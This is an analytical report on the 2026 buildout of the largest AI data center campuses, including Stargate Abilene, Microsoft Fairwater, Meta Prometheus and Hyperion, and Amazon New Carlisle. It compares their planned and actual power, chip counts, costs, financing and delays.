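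The Abilene project is also older than Stargate. O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026) recounts that developers first planned the site for cryptocurrency mining. Crusoe began building the data center in June 2024. At that stage, Oracle was going to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* (2025). Under Stargate, Microsoft dropped out of the arrangement. Crusoe and its investors own the buildings, Oracle leases them and owns the chips, and OpenAI uses the chips.

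### Eight buildings

Crusoe (2025) announced the full plan that March. The campus would have eight buildings, about 4 million square feet of floor space and 1.2 GW of power. Each building would hold up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" on a single network. Crusoe must have meant 50,000 GPUs per building, or 400,000 for the whole campus, because 50,000 NVL72 racks would contain 3.6 million GPUs and need many times the building's power.

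Oracle's deliveries fit this reading. Oracle co-CEO Clay Magouyrk said in late 2025 that the company had delivered 96,000 GB200s to Abilene, according to Stocktwits' *Oracle Stock Draws Investor Attention After Buildout Of Some Data Centers*. In September 2026 he gave a figure of 131,000 GPUs for the latest quarter, 1.9 times the previous quarter's number, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That puts the previous quarter at about 69,000. The three figures total 296,000, with only the winter quarter missing, and six buildings of 50,000 GPUs each would hold 300,000.

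The table compares the planned dates with the dates the buildings started running. The cumulative figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Buildings | Due | Running | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first half of 2025 | late September 2025 | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9 billion |
| 2 | first half of 2025 | late December 2025 | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8 billion |
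| 3 and 4 | March 2026 | between late May and August 2026 | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6 billion |
| 5 and 6 | mid-2026 | by 10 September 2026 | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4 billion |
| 7 and 8 | mid-2026, later the end of 2026 | "nearly complete" on 20 November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

Crusoe had promised only to energize the first two buildings by mid-2025. Oracle began delivering racks in June, so the first building probably had power roughly on time, but its chips were not all running until about three months later. That September, the *Oracle OAI Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025) listed one building as running and the other seven as due in mid-2026.

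Crusoe later said that it had built and energized the first two buildings in under a year. It seems to have counted from September 2024, when the structures began to go up, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The first building reached full operation 16 months after land clearing began at the end of May 2024, and the second after nearly 19 months. Even so, Cleanview had not measured a faster project. The site had a head start because its 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, could supply both buildings. The other six buildings needed a new 1 GW substation, which still looked unfinished in January 2026.

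During the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time, according to The Information, as cited by Cleanview.

Permits for buildings 3 and 4 gave a due date of March 2026. Epoch AI counted both as running in mid-April, but a few days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, enough for only the first two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction and a delay in the last two buildings from July to November. Epoch AI now lists buildings 3 and 4 as running from 23 May. That may still be a little early, because Cleanview reported in June that they were not yet online, and the roughly 69,000 GPUs Oracle delivered in the quarter ending in May would have filled only one building and part of the next.

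Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings were running by 1 November 2026, but it bases this date on how complete they looked in March and how long an earlier building took from the same stage. On 20 November, Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete". The safest count for early December is therefore six buildings with 618 MW of IT power, or about 0.9 GW of facility power. The remaining 0.3 GW will probably come online around the end of the year, about six months late. On this count, Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of facility power at least five months before Abilene.

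Abilene's use for training is better documented than that of most large campuses. Oracle says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there, which was released shortly before 10 September 2026. In late July, there was still no confirmation that buildings 5 to 8 were running, so most of the training probably took place in four buildings or fewer. At Epoch AI's prices, four buildings and their chips cost $15.6 billion, half the figure for the finished campus. The training may have used only some of this hardware, because each building's network connects only its own 50,000 GPUs and the other buildings may have been doing different work.

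### The cost of Abilene

The cost has two main parts: the buildings with their power equipment, and the computing equipment inside them. Different companies paid for each part, and the financing for the buildings is much better documented.

Crusoe, Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure funded all eight buildings through a joint venture that Crusoe (2025) valued at $15 billion. The first phase accounted for $3.4 billion of this. The joint venture raised $11.6 billion in debt and equity for the second phase, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*.

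The $15 billion joint venture total already includes JPMorgan's $2.3 billion loan for the first phase and the $7.1 billion second-phase loan reported in Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). Adding these loans to the total would overstate the cost of the buildings by more than $9 billion. The research firm Sacra lists $9.6 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity, which is the same money with slightly different rounding or timing.

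The on-site power plant is also included, since Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) lists 300 MW of on-site generation as part of the project. Crusoe applied for a permit for a natural gas plant of about 360 MW. Lockwood describes it as backup power, but Altman said when he visited the site, "We're burning gas to run this data center". The plant could supply about 30% of the finished campus's full load, so most of the electricity has to come from the grid.

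Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, puts the cost of data centers with gas plants at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview. At that rate, Abilene's 1.2 GW would cost $23 billion, about 50% more than the joint venture raised. Counting only its 824 MW of IT power gives $15.8 billion, which is much closer to the amount raised, so Lochmiller was probably counting IT power. Cleanview contrasts his figure with the typical cost of an empty building with a power supply, $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. If that lower figure is for facility power, this may explain some of the difference.

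The computing equipment is harder to price. Press reports in 2025 said that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for Abilene, which comes to $100,000 each for 400,000 GPUs. At Epoch AI's rate of $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site's computing equipment, including servers and networking, would cost only $21.4 billion, or about $54,000 per GPU. The gap could arise because "GB200" can mean either a single GPU or a superchip with two. If the $40 billion was meant to buy 400,000 superchips, the price per GPU would be a normal $50,000, but the order would fill two campuses of Abilene's size. Oracle may also have intended some of the chips for other sites.

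| Part | With Epoch AI's equipment price | With the reported chip purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and on-site power | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Chips, servers and networking | $21 billion | $40 billion |
| Total | $36 billion | $55 billion |

The lower total is more credible. It is somewhat above Epoch AI's own estimate of $31.2 billion, which assumes cheaper construction than the joint venture paid for. At Bernstein's figure of $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power for GB200 sites, the total would be $35 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates about $41 billion per gigawatt for an AI campus, two thirds of it for IT equipment. The total would then be $34 billion if that figure is per gigawatt of IT power, or $49 billion if it is per gigawatt of facility power. All of these totals could still omit some equipment, because Lancium, which developed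 the wider site, provides the grid connection and planned batteries and solar panels, and may have paid for some of this itself.

The contracts create the largest risk of double counting. Oracle pays Crusoe's joint venture rent under a 15-year lease, and OpenAI pays Oracle for computing. Adding either payment to the $36 billion would count the same assets twice.

### The dropped expansion

In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped a plan to expand Abilene beyond its eight buildings after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. The Information's main explanation, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026), was that the new site's chips would have been outdated by the time it had power. The expansion would have added about 600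 MW, but its power supply was roughly a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling Vera Rubin systems, while OpenAI would have been committed to Blackwell chips at the new site. The two explanations are compatible, since lenders would also have had reason to worry about a building whose chips were outdated when it opened.

Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" on 9 March but did not address the expansion lease. It said instead that two buildings were fully operational and that it had completed the leasing for a separate 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, largely confirmed the report, writing that the company had "considered expanding it further" and had chosen to put the capacity in other locations. Bloomberg was therefore right that the expansion was canceled, but the original eight buildings were not.

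In another post the next day, Oracle said that Abilene was on schedule and that any claim of a delay to its planned capacity was inaccurate. But on 27 March, Crusoe (2026) wrote that it expected to finish the second phase by the end of 2026, instead of by the middle of the year as it had previously promised.

To keep AMD's chips out of the vacant site, Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold it and approached Meta about a lease. Microsoft eventually took the site, where Crusoe is building it two data centers with 336 MW of IT power each, and a 900 MW power plant. Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027. The 2.1 GW total now quoted for Abilene includes the Microsoft campus, so only 1.2 GW of it belongs to Stargate.

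### The other sites

Abilene is a small part of the capacity OpenAI has agreed to rent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of additional capacity in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years. That September, the partners announced five more US sites. With Abilene and some projects by the cloud company CoreWeave, these brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and its planned investment to over $400 billion within three years, according to DBTA's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank Expand Stargate AI Data Center Sites*. The companies said this put them ahead of schedule to reach the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank Unveil $500 Bln Stargate AI Data Centers*. That goal counted planned and contracted capacity, and the companies had only one building running at the time.

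The dollar figures are not reliable measures of construction costs. The Oracle deal averages about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, within the usual range for long-term computing rentals, so its total value is a sum of future payments. The $400 billion for 7 GW works out to $57 billion per gigawatt, well above the $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt that sites built so far have cost. The partners may have expected more expensive chips or combined rent with construction costs.

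The next table lists the planned capacity of the seven US sites, taken from Epoch AI's April 2026 survey *OpenAI Stargate*, and any later news.

| Site | Planned facility power | Chip owner | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Oracle | six of eight buildings running, September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Oracle | first racks due within weeks, November 2026 |
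| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Oracle | under construction, with energy delays, September 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Oracle | under construction, June 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Oracle | foundation work, February 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SoftBank | steel frame and roofing on the first building, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | SoftBank | some land cleared, February 2026 |

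Planned capacity totals about 9.5 GW. Abilene's six running buildings, the only ones in the table known to have working chips, provide just under a tenth of it. In April, Epoch AI expected all the others except Lordstown, which had no date, to be complete by the end of 2028. The four unfinished Oracle sites have a combined 6.9 GW of facility power, so the 4.5 GW in Oracle's contract is probably IT power.

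Shackelford, about 20 km from Abilene, is the furthest along of these. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 1.4 GW of IT power, 3.6 million H100-equivalents and a cost of $53 billion. The developer, Vantage, has ordered more than 670 gas engines to power it. By 20 November, the site had all its permits, and Oracle expected to hand over the first Vera Rubin racks to OpenAI within weeks. Those racks would be a small fraction of the campus.

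The New Mexico site, known as Project Jupiter, is in more trouble. It is supposed to run on 2.45 GW of natural gas fuel cells, but in March 2026 the state's land office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied them. In April, Oracle still described construction as on schedule. By July, SemiAnalysis thought the gas problem could delay the site by a year or two, according to ServerNews. In September, Oracle sent the developer a *force majeure* notice, a formal claim that events outside a party's control are affecting a contract (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, last updated a week before news of the notice, projects full capacity of 5.1 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2028. A delay of a year or more now seems likely.

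Reports of a wider delay go back to late 2025, when Oracle reportedly pushed some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028. Oracle denied this, saying it had agreed on the delivery dates with OpenAI and was meeting every milestone. Briefly's *Oracle insists its $300B contract with OpenAI is on schedule* noted that the report and the denial could both be true, because the contract might allow a site to slip by a year without Oracle missing a deadline. Epoch AI's completion dates are consistent with the reported change, but they apply to whole campuses, and some buildings should open much earlier.

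None of this has reduced the planned total. OpenAI said it was moving the capacity from the Abilene expansion to other places, and in August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus so far counts only as announced capacity, but it would provide slightly more than the seven earlier sites combined. At $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $300 billion to $400 billion to build and fill with chips.

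The plans have grown much faster than the computing OpenAI can use. Nearly two years into the four-year program, the six running buildings at Abilene account for roughly $23 billion to $27 billion of investment, about a quarter of the $100 billion that the partners said they would start deploying immediately. Total spending to date must be higher, because the companies have also paid for unfinished buildings and uninstalled chips.

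Much of the financial risk falls on Oracle, which has to buy most of the chips before OpenAI pays for using them. Tom's Hardware reported in March that Oracle had more than $100 billion of debt. In the quarter Oracle reported in September, its capital expenditure was $28.5 billion and its revenue was $19.3 billion, although customers' advance payments covered over a third of the spending. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that deals in which one company uses the computing and others own and finance it can hide how much each has promised to pay. Such deals also leave investors dependent on a single tenant.

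In November 2026, after raising $20 billion in capital, Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, noted that the company dismissed in advance any report to the contrary. Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow (more cash coming in than it spends on operations and new equipment) until the second half of fiscal 2028, which ends in May 2028. According to Epoch AI's dates, none of Oracle's four unfinished Stargate campuses will be complete by then.

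## The Fairwater, Prometheus, Hyperion and New Carlisle campuses

While Oracle and OpenAI were building Abilene, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were building campuses of similar size. By December 2026, chips were running at Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, Meta's Prometheus and Amazon's New Carlisle, but not at Meta's Hyperion, which has the largest announced budget of the five. The companies' first budgets were $3.3 billion for Fairwater in Wisconsin, $10 billion for Hyperion and $11 billion for New Carlisle. These sums are too small to include most of the chips, so they can't be compared directly with a forecast of a $10 billion or $100 billion cluster. Epoch AI is the main source for what the sites contain, and it again calculates costs by multiplying IT power by about $38 million per megawatt.

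### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft announced a data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in May 2024 and pledged to invest $3.3 billion. In September 2025, the company said it was on track to open the data center in early 2026 (Microsoft blog, *Made in Wisconsin*) and promised $4 billion for a second one next door (FOX6 News, *Microsoft in Wisconsin; new $4B investment in Mount Pleasant datacenter*). In January 2026, the village board approved 15 more buildings on two further campuses, worth more than $13 billion (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026). The announced total grew from $3.3 billion to over $20 billion in under two years.

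Particle.news' *Mount Pleasant Approves Microsoft Plans for 15 More Data Centers* describes the $13 billion as the buildings' taxable value in village documents, whereas the earlier figures were pledges. It gives the buildings' power as about 2 GW at full buildout, which works out to about $6.5 billion per gigawatt, less than Epoch AI's estimate for construction alone.

In October 2026, Microsoft asked to replace nine of the 15 buildings with seven larger ones. *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reported that the floor space on that part of the site would rise from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet, and that Microsoft wanted the capacity sooner. The estimated taxable value per acre fell by about a quarter, but a village spokesperson attributed this to more cautious valuation. The revision therefore does not show that Microsoft was cutting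 back.

The first building started up on 16 April 2026 with 369 MW of IT power and 446,000 H100-equivalents, at an estimated cost of $14.0 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. At Epoch AI's construction price of $12 million per megawatt, the building and its power equipment account for about $4.4 billion of that cost. The original $3.3 billion pledge was probably for this part of the project.

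The building closely matches the supercomputer that Microsoft was planning in March 2024 to launch for OpenAI around 2026, at a cost of up to $10 billion. Epoch AI considers OpenAI a likely user of the site. The building's estimated cost is 40% above the reported maximum, and its date matches the plan.

Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the first building was fully operational and had been finished ahead of schedule. It is unclear which schedule Microsoft meant. Epoch AI cites a Microsoft timeline from early 2025 in which the "southern datacenter buildings" would be complete by late 2026. The first building beat that date by several months, but the second, if the timeline included it, will miss it by more than a year. In *Mount Pleasant*, Lockwood recorded a plan for the second building to enter production in 2027, and Microsoft now gives 2028. Epoch AI still expects the second building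 in February 2027, based on how much later land clearing began there than at the first building and on a Microsoft statement from March 2025 that the first phase was on track. Microsoft's date seems safer because the company knows when its chips and power will arrive.

Epoch AI projects that the Wisconsin campus will have 2,263 MW of IT power by May 2028, at a cost of $85.7 billion. The campus ranks first among future sites in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The date looks too early. It depends on nine more buildings opening two years after the land was graded in May 2026, but in October Microsoft was still redesigning them and had not started putting up walls. Lehr (2026) reported in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* that the 15 buildings could take a decade.

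The projected power may also be too high. Epoch AI's figure for the nine buildings works out to about 1.8 GW of facility power. These appear to be the nine buildings in the January plan, which together had under 60% of the floor space of all 15. If power is proportional to floor space, their share of Microsoft's 2 GW would be about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI has already moved the completion date once. In November 2025 it forecast that the whole campus would be running by September 2027.

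The other Fairwater site is in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta. The developer QTS built it, with Microsoft as the tenant. Microsoft unveiled it in November 2025, a month after the first two buildings had started up, so there was hardly any earlier public commitment to compare with the result. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the other two buildings to 14 June 2026, which brought the site to 636 MW of IT power, 769,000 H100-equivalents and $24.1 billion. Atlanta has about 70% more capacity than the Wisconsin site, which gets most of the publicity.

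### One training run on several campuses

Microsoft presents the two Fairwater sites as parts of one machine. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes Atlanta as connected to Wisconsin, to older AI supercomputers and to the company's wider cloud. The link is a dedicated fiber-optic network called the AI WAN (wide area network). According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the network has 120,000 miles of fiber, some newly built and some bought years ago and repurposed. It stays free of congestion because ordinary cloud traffic does not use it.

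Distance matters because chips in a training run exchange data in two ways. Within a building, each chip may hold only a slice of the model, so the chips have to pass results to each other many times during every training step. Larger groups of chips can each hold a complete copy of the model and process different data. These groups need to combine their corrections to the model only once per step, which may last several seconds.

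Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 km per second. The two Fairwater sites are roughly 1,100 km apart, so a signal takes at least 5.5 milliseconds each way, compared with a microsecond or two across a building. An 11-millisecond round trip would severely slow the first kind of exchange but make little difference to the second, which needs a high-capacity link. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 2 terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds to send at 10 terabits per second.

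The natural arrangement is therefore to keep each copy of the model inside one site and use the long link only to combine corrections. Google described something similar in its December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models. It trained the largest of them across several data centers, splitting the model within each group of chips and the data between groups. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, long-distance delay is the main thing Microsoft still has to manage, because each site's design already keeps internal delays short.

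Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, made the strongest claim for the network when he described it in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* as "a network of sites supporting that one job". He said this in November 2025, five months before the Wisconsin building was running, when only Microsoft's older sites could have shared a job with Atlanta. TechInformed also lists several users, including OpenAI, Microsoft's research team and its Copilot products, so much of the network's capacity probably goes to separate jobs.

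If distant sites can share a training run, the size of "the largest cluster" depends on what counts as one cluster. The table lists four possible sizes for late 2026.

| What counts as one cluster | Largest | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A campus, by power | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW of IT power |
| A campus, by computing speed | Colossus 2 | 1.11 million H100-equivalents |
| The two Fairwater sites | Wisconsin and Atlanta | 1.22 million H100-equivalents, 1,005 MW, $38.1 billion |
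| Amazon's sites for Anthropic | New Carlisle and two others | about 1.5 million H100-equivalents |

The last row is the least certain. It adds two more Amazon sites, Madison Mega Site and Ridgeland, using figures Epoch AI published around June 2026, one of which is a projection for September. *Amazon's Constellation of Compute* describes a plan to connect New Carlisle with data centers in Mississippi and elsewhere into an "ultracluster", but the plan doesn't mean the sites are already used together to train one model.

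The boundary of a campus is set by convention. Microsoft plans another data center in Kenosha, about 8 miles (13 km) from its Mount Pleasant campus, which is beyond the 10 km that Epoch AI usually allows for a single site.

Companies can take advantage of this. In November 2025, Amazon (2025) called Project Rainier, the group of sites that includes New Carlisle, "the world's largest AI supercomputer". In June 2026, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said Wisconsin was home to the world's most powerful one. Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin building then had only 40% of the computing speed of Colossus 2, and less than 60% of that of Microsoft's own site in Atlanta. Smith may have meant the whole network, or what a single building could do.

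### Prometheus and its tents

Mark Zuckerberg announced Prometheus in July 2025 as Meta's first gigawatt cluster, due in 2026 in New Albany, Ohio. Particle.news' *Meta Unveils Plans for 1GW Prometheus and 5GW Hyperion AI Superclusters* reported that Meta would put some of the chips in tents to meet that date.

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) traces Meta's Prometheus campus to a conventional data center begun in 2017, which Meta converted for AI use in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes the campus as a mix of Meta's own buildings, space rented from other companies and weatherproof tents, spread along the length of a business park.

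The tents contain prefabricated power and cooling modules. They lack the diesel generators that normally provide backup power, which Data Centre Magazine (2026) described as trading reliability for speed. Training tolerates power cuts better than answering users' questions does, because an interrupted run can resume from its last saved state. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* estimates that each chip costs about $60,000, and Meta planned to put tens of thousands of them in the tents.

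The tents saved Meta construction time. Workers began clearing land for the northern group in June 2025, and the first five tents had roofs by January 2026. But each group of six tents needs a gas plant to power it, and the plants took longer. By the end of August, 12 northern tents looked finished, but none was running because the first of their two power plants had its turbines in place but had not started.

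On 31 August, a company called RAAD filmed the six southern tents from a drone with an infrared camera. The roof vents were hot on four tents and cold on the other two. The video also suggested that about 139 MW of the adjacent plant's 200 MW of turbines was operating. That is 69% of the turbine capacity, close to the 67% of tents with hot vents, so the two observations support each other.

Epoch AI estimates that the site's IT power rose from 76 MW in October 2025 to 368 MW in January 2026 and 471 MW at the end of August, by which time the site had cost about $17.8 billion. Epoch AI expected another 205 MW by 30 November 2026, once both gas plants were fully running, which would bring the site to 676 MW and its total cost to $25.6 billion. Epoch AI's latest ranking already includes this increase, but the date comes from project schedules, so 471 MW is the latest figure confirmed by observation.

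Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.2 for a company like Meta converts these figures to about 0.57 GW of facility power in August and 0.81 GW at the end of November. Meta has therefore probably missed its target of a gigawatt in 2026, although it will have met it if the November estimate is too low by a factor of 1.4. On Epoch AI's timeline, the site passes a gigawatt of facility power in July 2027. A year later, when a third gas plant is due, it reaches 1,022 MW of IT power at a cost of $38.7 billion.

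Outsiders were more optimistic at the start of 2026. GlobeSt reported in January that Epoch AI expected Prometheus to have more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. In June, Epoch AI still estimated that the campus had about 680,000 H100-equivalents in mid-May. It has since cut that figure to 419,000, probably because it had counted finished tents as running ones.

Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* names Prometheus among the sites that have held first place for computing capacity, but on the revised figures Prometheus never led. Fairwater Atlanta took the lead in October 2025 and New Carlisle in late December. Atlanta regained it on 14 June 2026 and lost it to Colossus 2 a day later, though the dates are too imprecise to establish a one-day lead.

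### Hyperion's growing budget

Meta has revised its plans for Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, more dramatically than those for any other site here.

| Date | Planned power | Announced cost |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 GW | $10 billion |
| July 2025 | up to 5 GW, over several years | |
| October 2025 | 2 GW | $27 billion |
| July 2026 | 5 GW | over $50 billion |

Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana* gives the original plan for Hyperion as $10 billion for 4 million square feet of buildings on 2,250 acres. Tom's Hardware's *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW* puts the initial capacity at 2 GW. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had quietly bought another 1,400 acres by March 2026. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives the July 2026 plan as nearly 10 million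 square feet and 5 GW of IT capacity.

Hyperion's projected cost rose from $10 billion to $27 billion without any increase in power capacity. In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture to build the campus for up to $27 billion with funds managed by Blue Owl, the asset manager that had also backed Abilene. MTS's *Follow the risk*, an annotated breakdown of the deal, explains that this covers the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, or about $13.5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's figure for construction is close to that, at $12 million per megawatt, so the increase probably reflects a more realistic price for the same facilities.

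MTS lists $27.3 billion of bonds and about $9.5 billion of equity as funding. Blue Owl contributed roughly $7 billion of the equity in cash, and Meta contributed about $2.5 billion in land and early work. The total of $36.8 billion is almost $10 billion more than the $27 billion development cost, and some of the difference may go toward interest during construction. The bonds and equity fund the development cost, so adding them to it would count the same spending twice.

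Quartz (2026) reported a further increase in Hyperion's cost, from $27 billion to over $50 billion, as its planned capacity rose from 2 GW to 5 GW. The new total is only about $10 billion per gigawatt, so it must again exclude the chips. Filling 5 GW of IT capacity at Epoch AI's price would bring the cost to $190 billion. A headline in The Next Web put Hyperion at $200 billion, which is about right for the complete campus. Hyperion would be the first of these sites to pass $100 billion, but only if Meta builds and fills most of the 5 GW.

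Hyperion's timeline is much less clear than the headlines suggest. Meta expects the first phase to be running in 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* estimates that this phase will have 1,632 MW of IT power and 4.1 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, and will cost $61.8 billion. Several sources give a similar scale. Meta has requested a grid load of 1.8 GW, S&P Global research describes a 2.064 GW campus, and the first three gas turbines can supply 2.26 GW.

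According to Epoch AI, no comparable documents exist for 5 GW at this one site, and Meta has promised it only "once complete". The documents therefore support an expectation of about 2 GW by 2030, while 5 GW is an ambition without a date. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, by measuredai, gives Hyperion's target as "up to 5 GW beginning in 2028", which could be misread as 5 GW in 2028.

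Meta's agreement to pay for power plants is the best evidence that it is serious about the larger figure. In August 2025, state regulators approved three gas plants totaling 2.3 GW, to be run by the utility Entergy. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center* that Meta would fund seven more, adding 5.2 GW, along with 2.5 GW of solar power. Fortune calculated that the ten gas plants would increase Louisiana's grid capacity by more than 30%.

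A campus with 5 GW of IT power would need about 6 GW at its peak, so 7.5 GW of gas generation would cover that and leave a reserve. But the new plants will feed the state's grid, and other customers could use their power if Meta built less than it planned or put some of the capacity elsewhere.

By April 2026, Hyperion's first two buildings had roofs and most of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI expected new power stations for the 1.8 GW load to be in service by 1 December 2026. If they are, Hyperion will have enough power for a campus larger than any now running, but its first chips will not start work until about 13 months later. The state of Louisiana already calls it Meta's largest training cluster in a press release.

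### New Carlisle and its Trainium chips

Amazon built its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic. It announced the project in 2024 with a budget of $11 billion. The full plan is for 30 buildings drawing up to 2.2 GW, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025). When Amazon formally opened the site in October 2025, seven buildings were running, with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

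Amazon's claimed build time, like xAI's, depends on which date counts as the start. TelcoNews reported that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* shows workers clearing land in February 2024 and dates the seven buildings to June 2025, 16 months later. Amazon built almost twice as much capacity in about the same time as the first two buildings at Abilene, which took 16 and nearly 19 months.

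| Date | Buildings | IT power | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 | $15.1 billion |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 471,000 | $23.7 billion |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 686,000 | $34.5 billion |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 | $72.9 billion |

In the first row, nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips equal 300,000 H100s, so each Trainium2 has slightly more than 0.6 of an H100's peak speed. A headline figure of a million Trainium2 chips therefore means 600,000 to 650,000 H100-equivalents.

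New Carlisle's chips also need more power for the same work. The site has 1.27 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 kW at Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia's newer chips. This is why New Carlisle is first by power in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking but third by computing speed, behind Colossus 2 and Abilene. New Carlisle is second by speed if the last two buildings at Abilene are not yet running. Amazon's capacity therefore looks larger in a forecast measured in gigawatts than in one measured in H100-equivalent chips. Epoch AI expects the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle to use Trainium3 chips, which would narrow the gap.

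Blackridge Research's *AWS Project Rainier, Indiana* reports that Amazon and Anthropic expected to have a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had about 720,000 to 780,000 by then and passed a million in March 2026, about three months late. But Anthropic was also using Amazon's Madison Mega Site, which had another 210,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's wider fleet probably reached a million on time, since the two sites together had that many if Madison's chips were also Trainium2.

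New Carlisle may have been the first campus to draw a gigawatt. Its 910 MW in March 2026 corresponds to about 1.1 GW of facility power, and Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt later, between April and mid-June. But the evidence is weaker than for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's buildings, and nobody has publicly confirmed when the buildings after the first seven opened. Epoch AI estimates those dates from when roofs and generators were completed and how long earlier buildings took.

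Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records the latest increase in capacity for 19 October 2026. That date is estimated from a rule of thumb that a building starts running five months after its roof is complete, plus four months because the cooling units looked unfinished. Without that increase, the site has 910 MW.

The $39.3 billion estimate may be too high because Epoch AI's price per megawatt comes from a site full of Nvidia servers, while Amazon designs its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. The $11 billion budget is certainly too low to cover the whole campus. At Epoch AI's price, it would pay for the construction of only about 0.9 GW of IT power, with nothing left for chips.

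In November 2025, Amazon announced another $15 billion for northern Indiana, which would add 2.4 GW. Amazon said the new money is for other sites in the state, so it should not count toward New Carlisle. Blackridge Research does count it, treating the combined $26 billion as two phases of the same project.

### Google's linked sites

Google spreads its computing over more sites than its rivals do, and its costs are harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that Google's largest site is in Pryor, Oklahoma, and its *Google Pryor (North)* puts the site at 368 MW of IT power, 637,000 H100-equivalents and $13.9 billion. Almost all of this is in one building, a converted warehouse. Drone footage from September 2026 showed the building's cooling tower fans spinning, so it was running.

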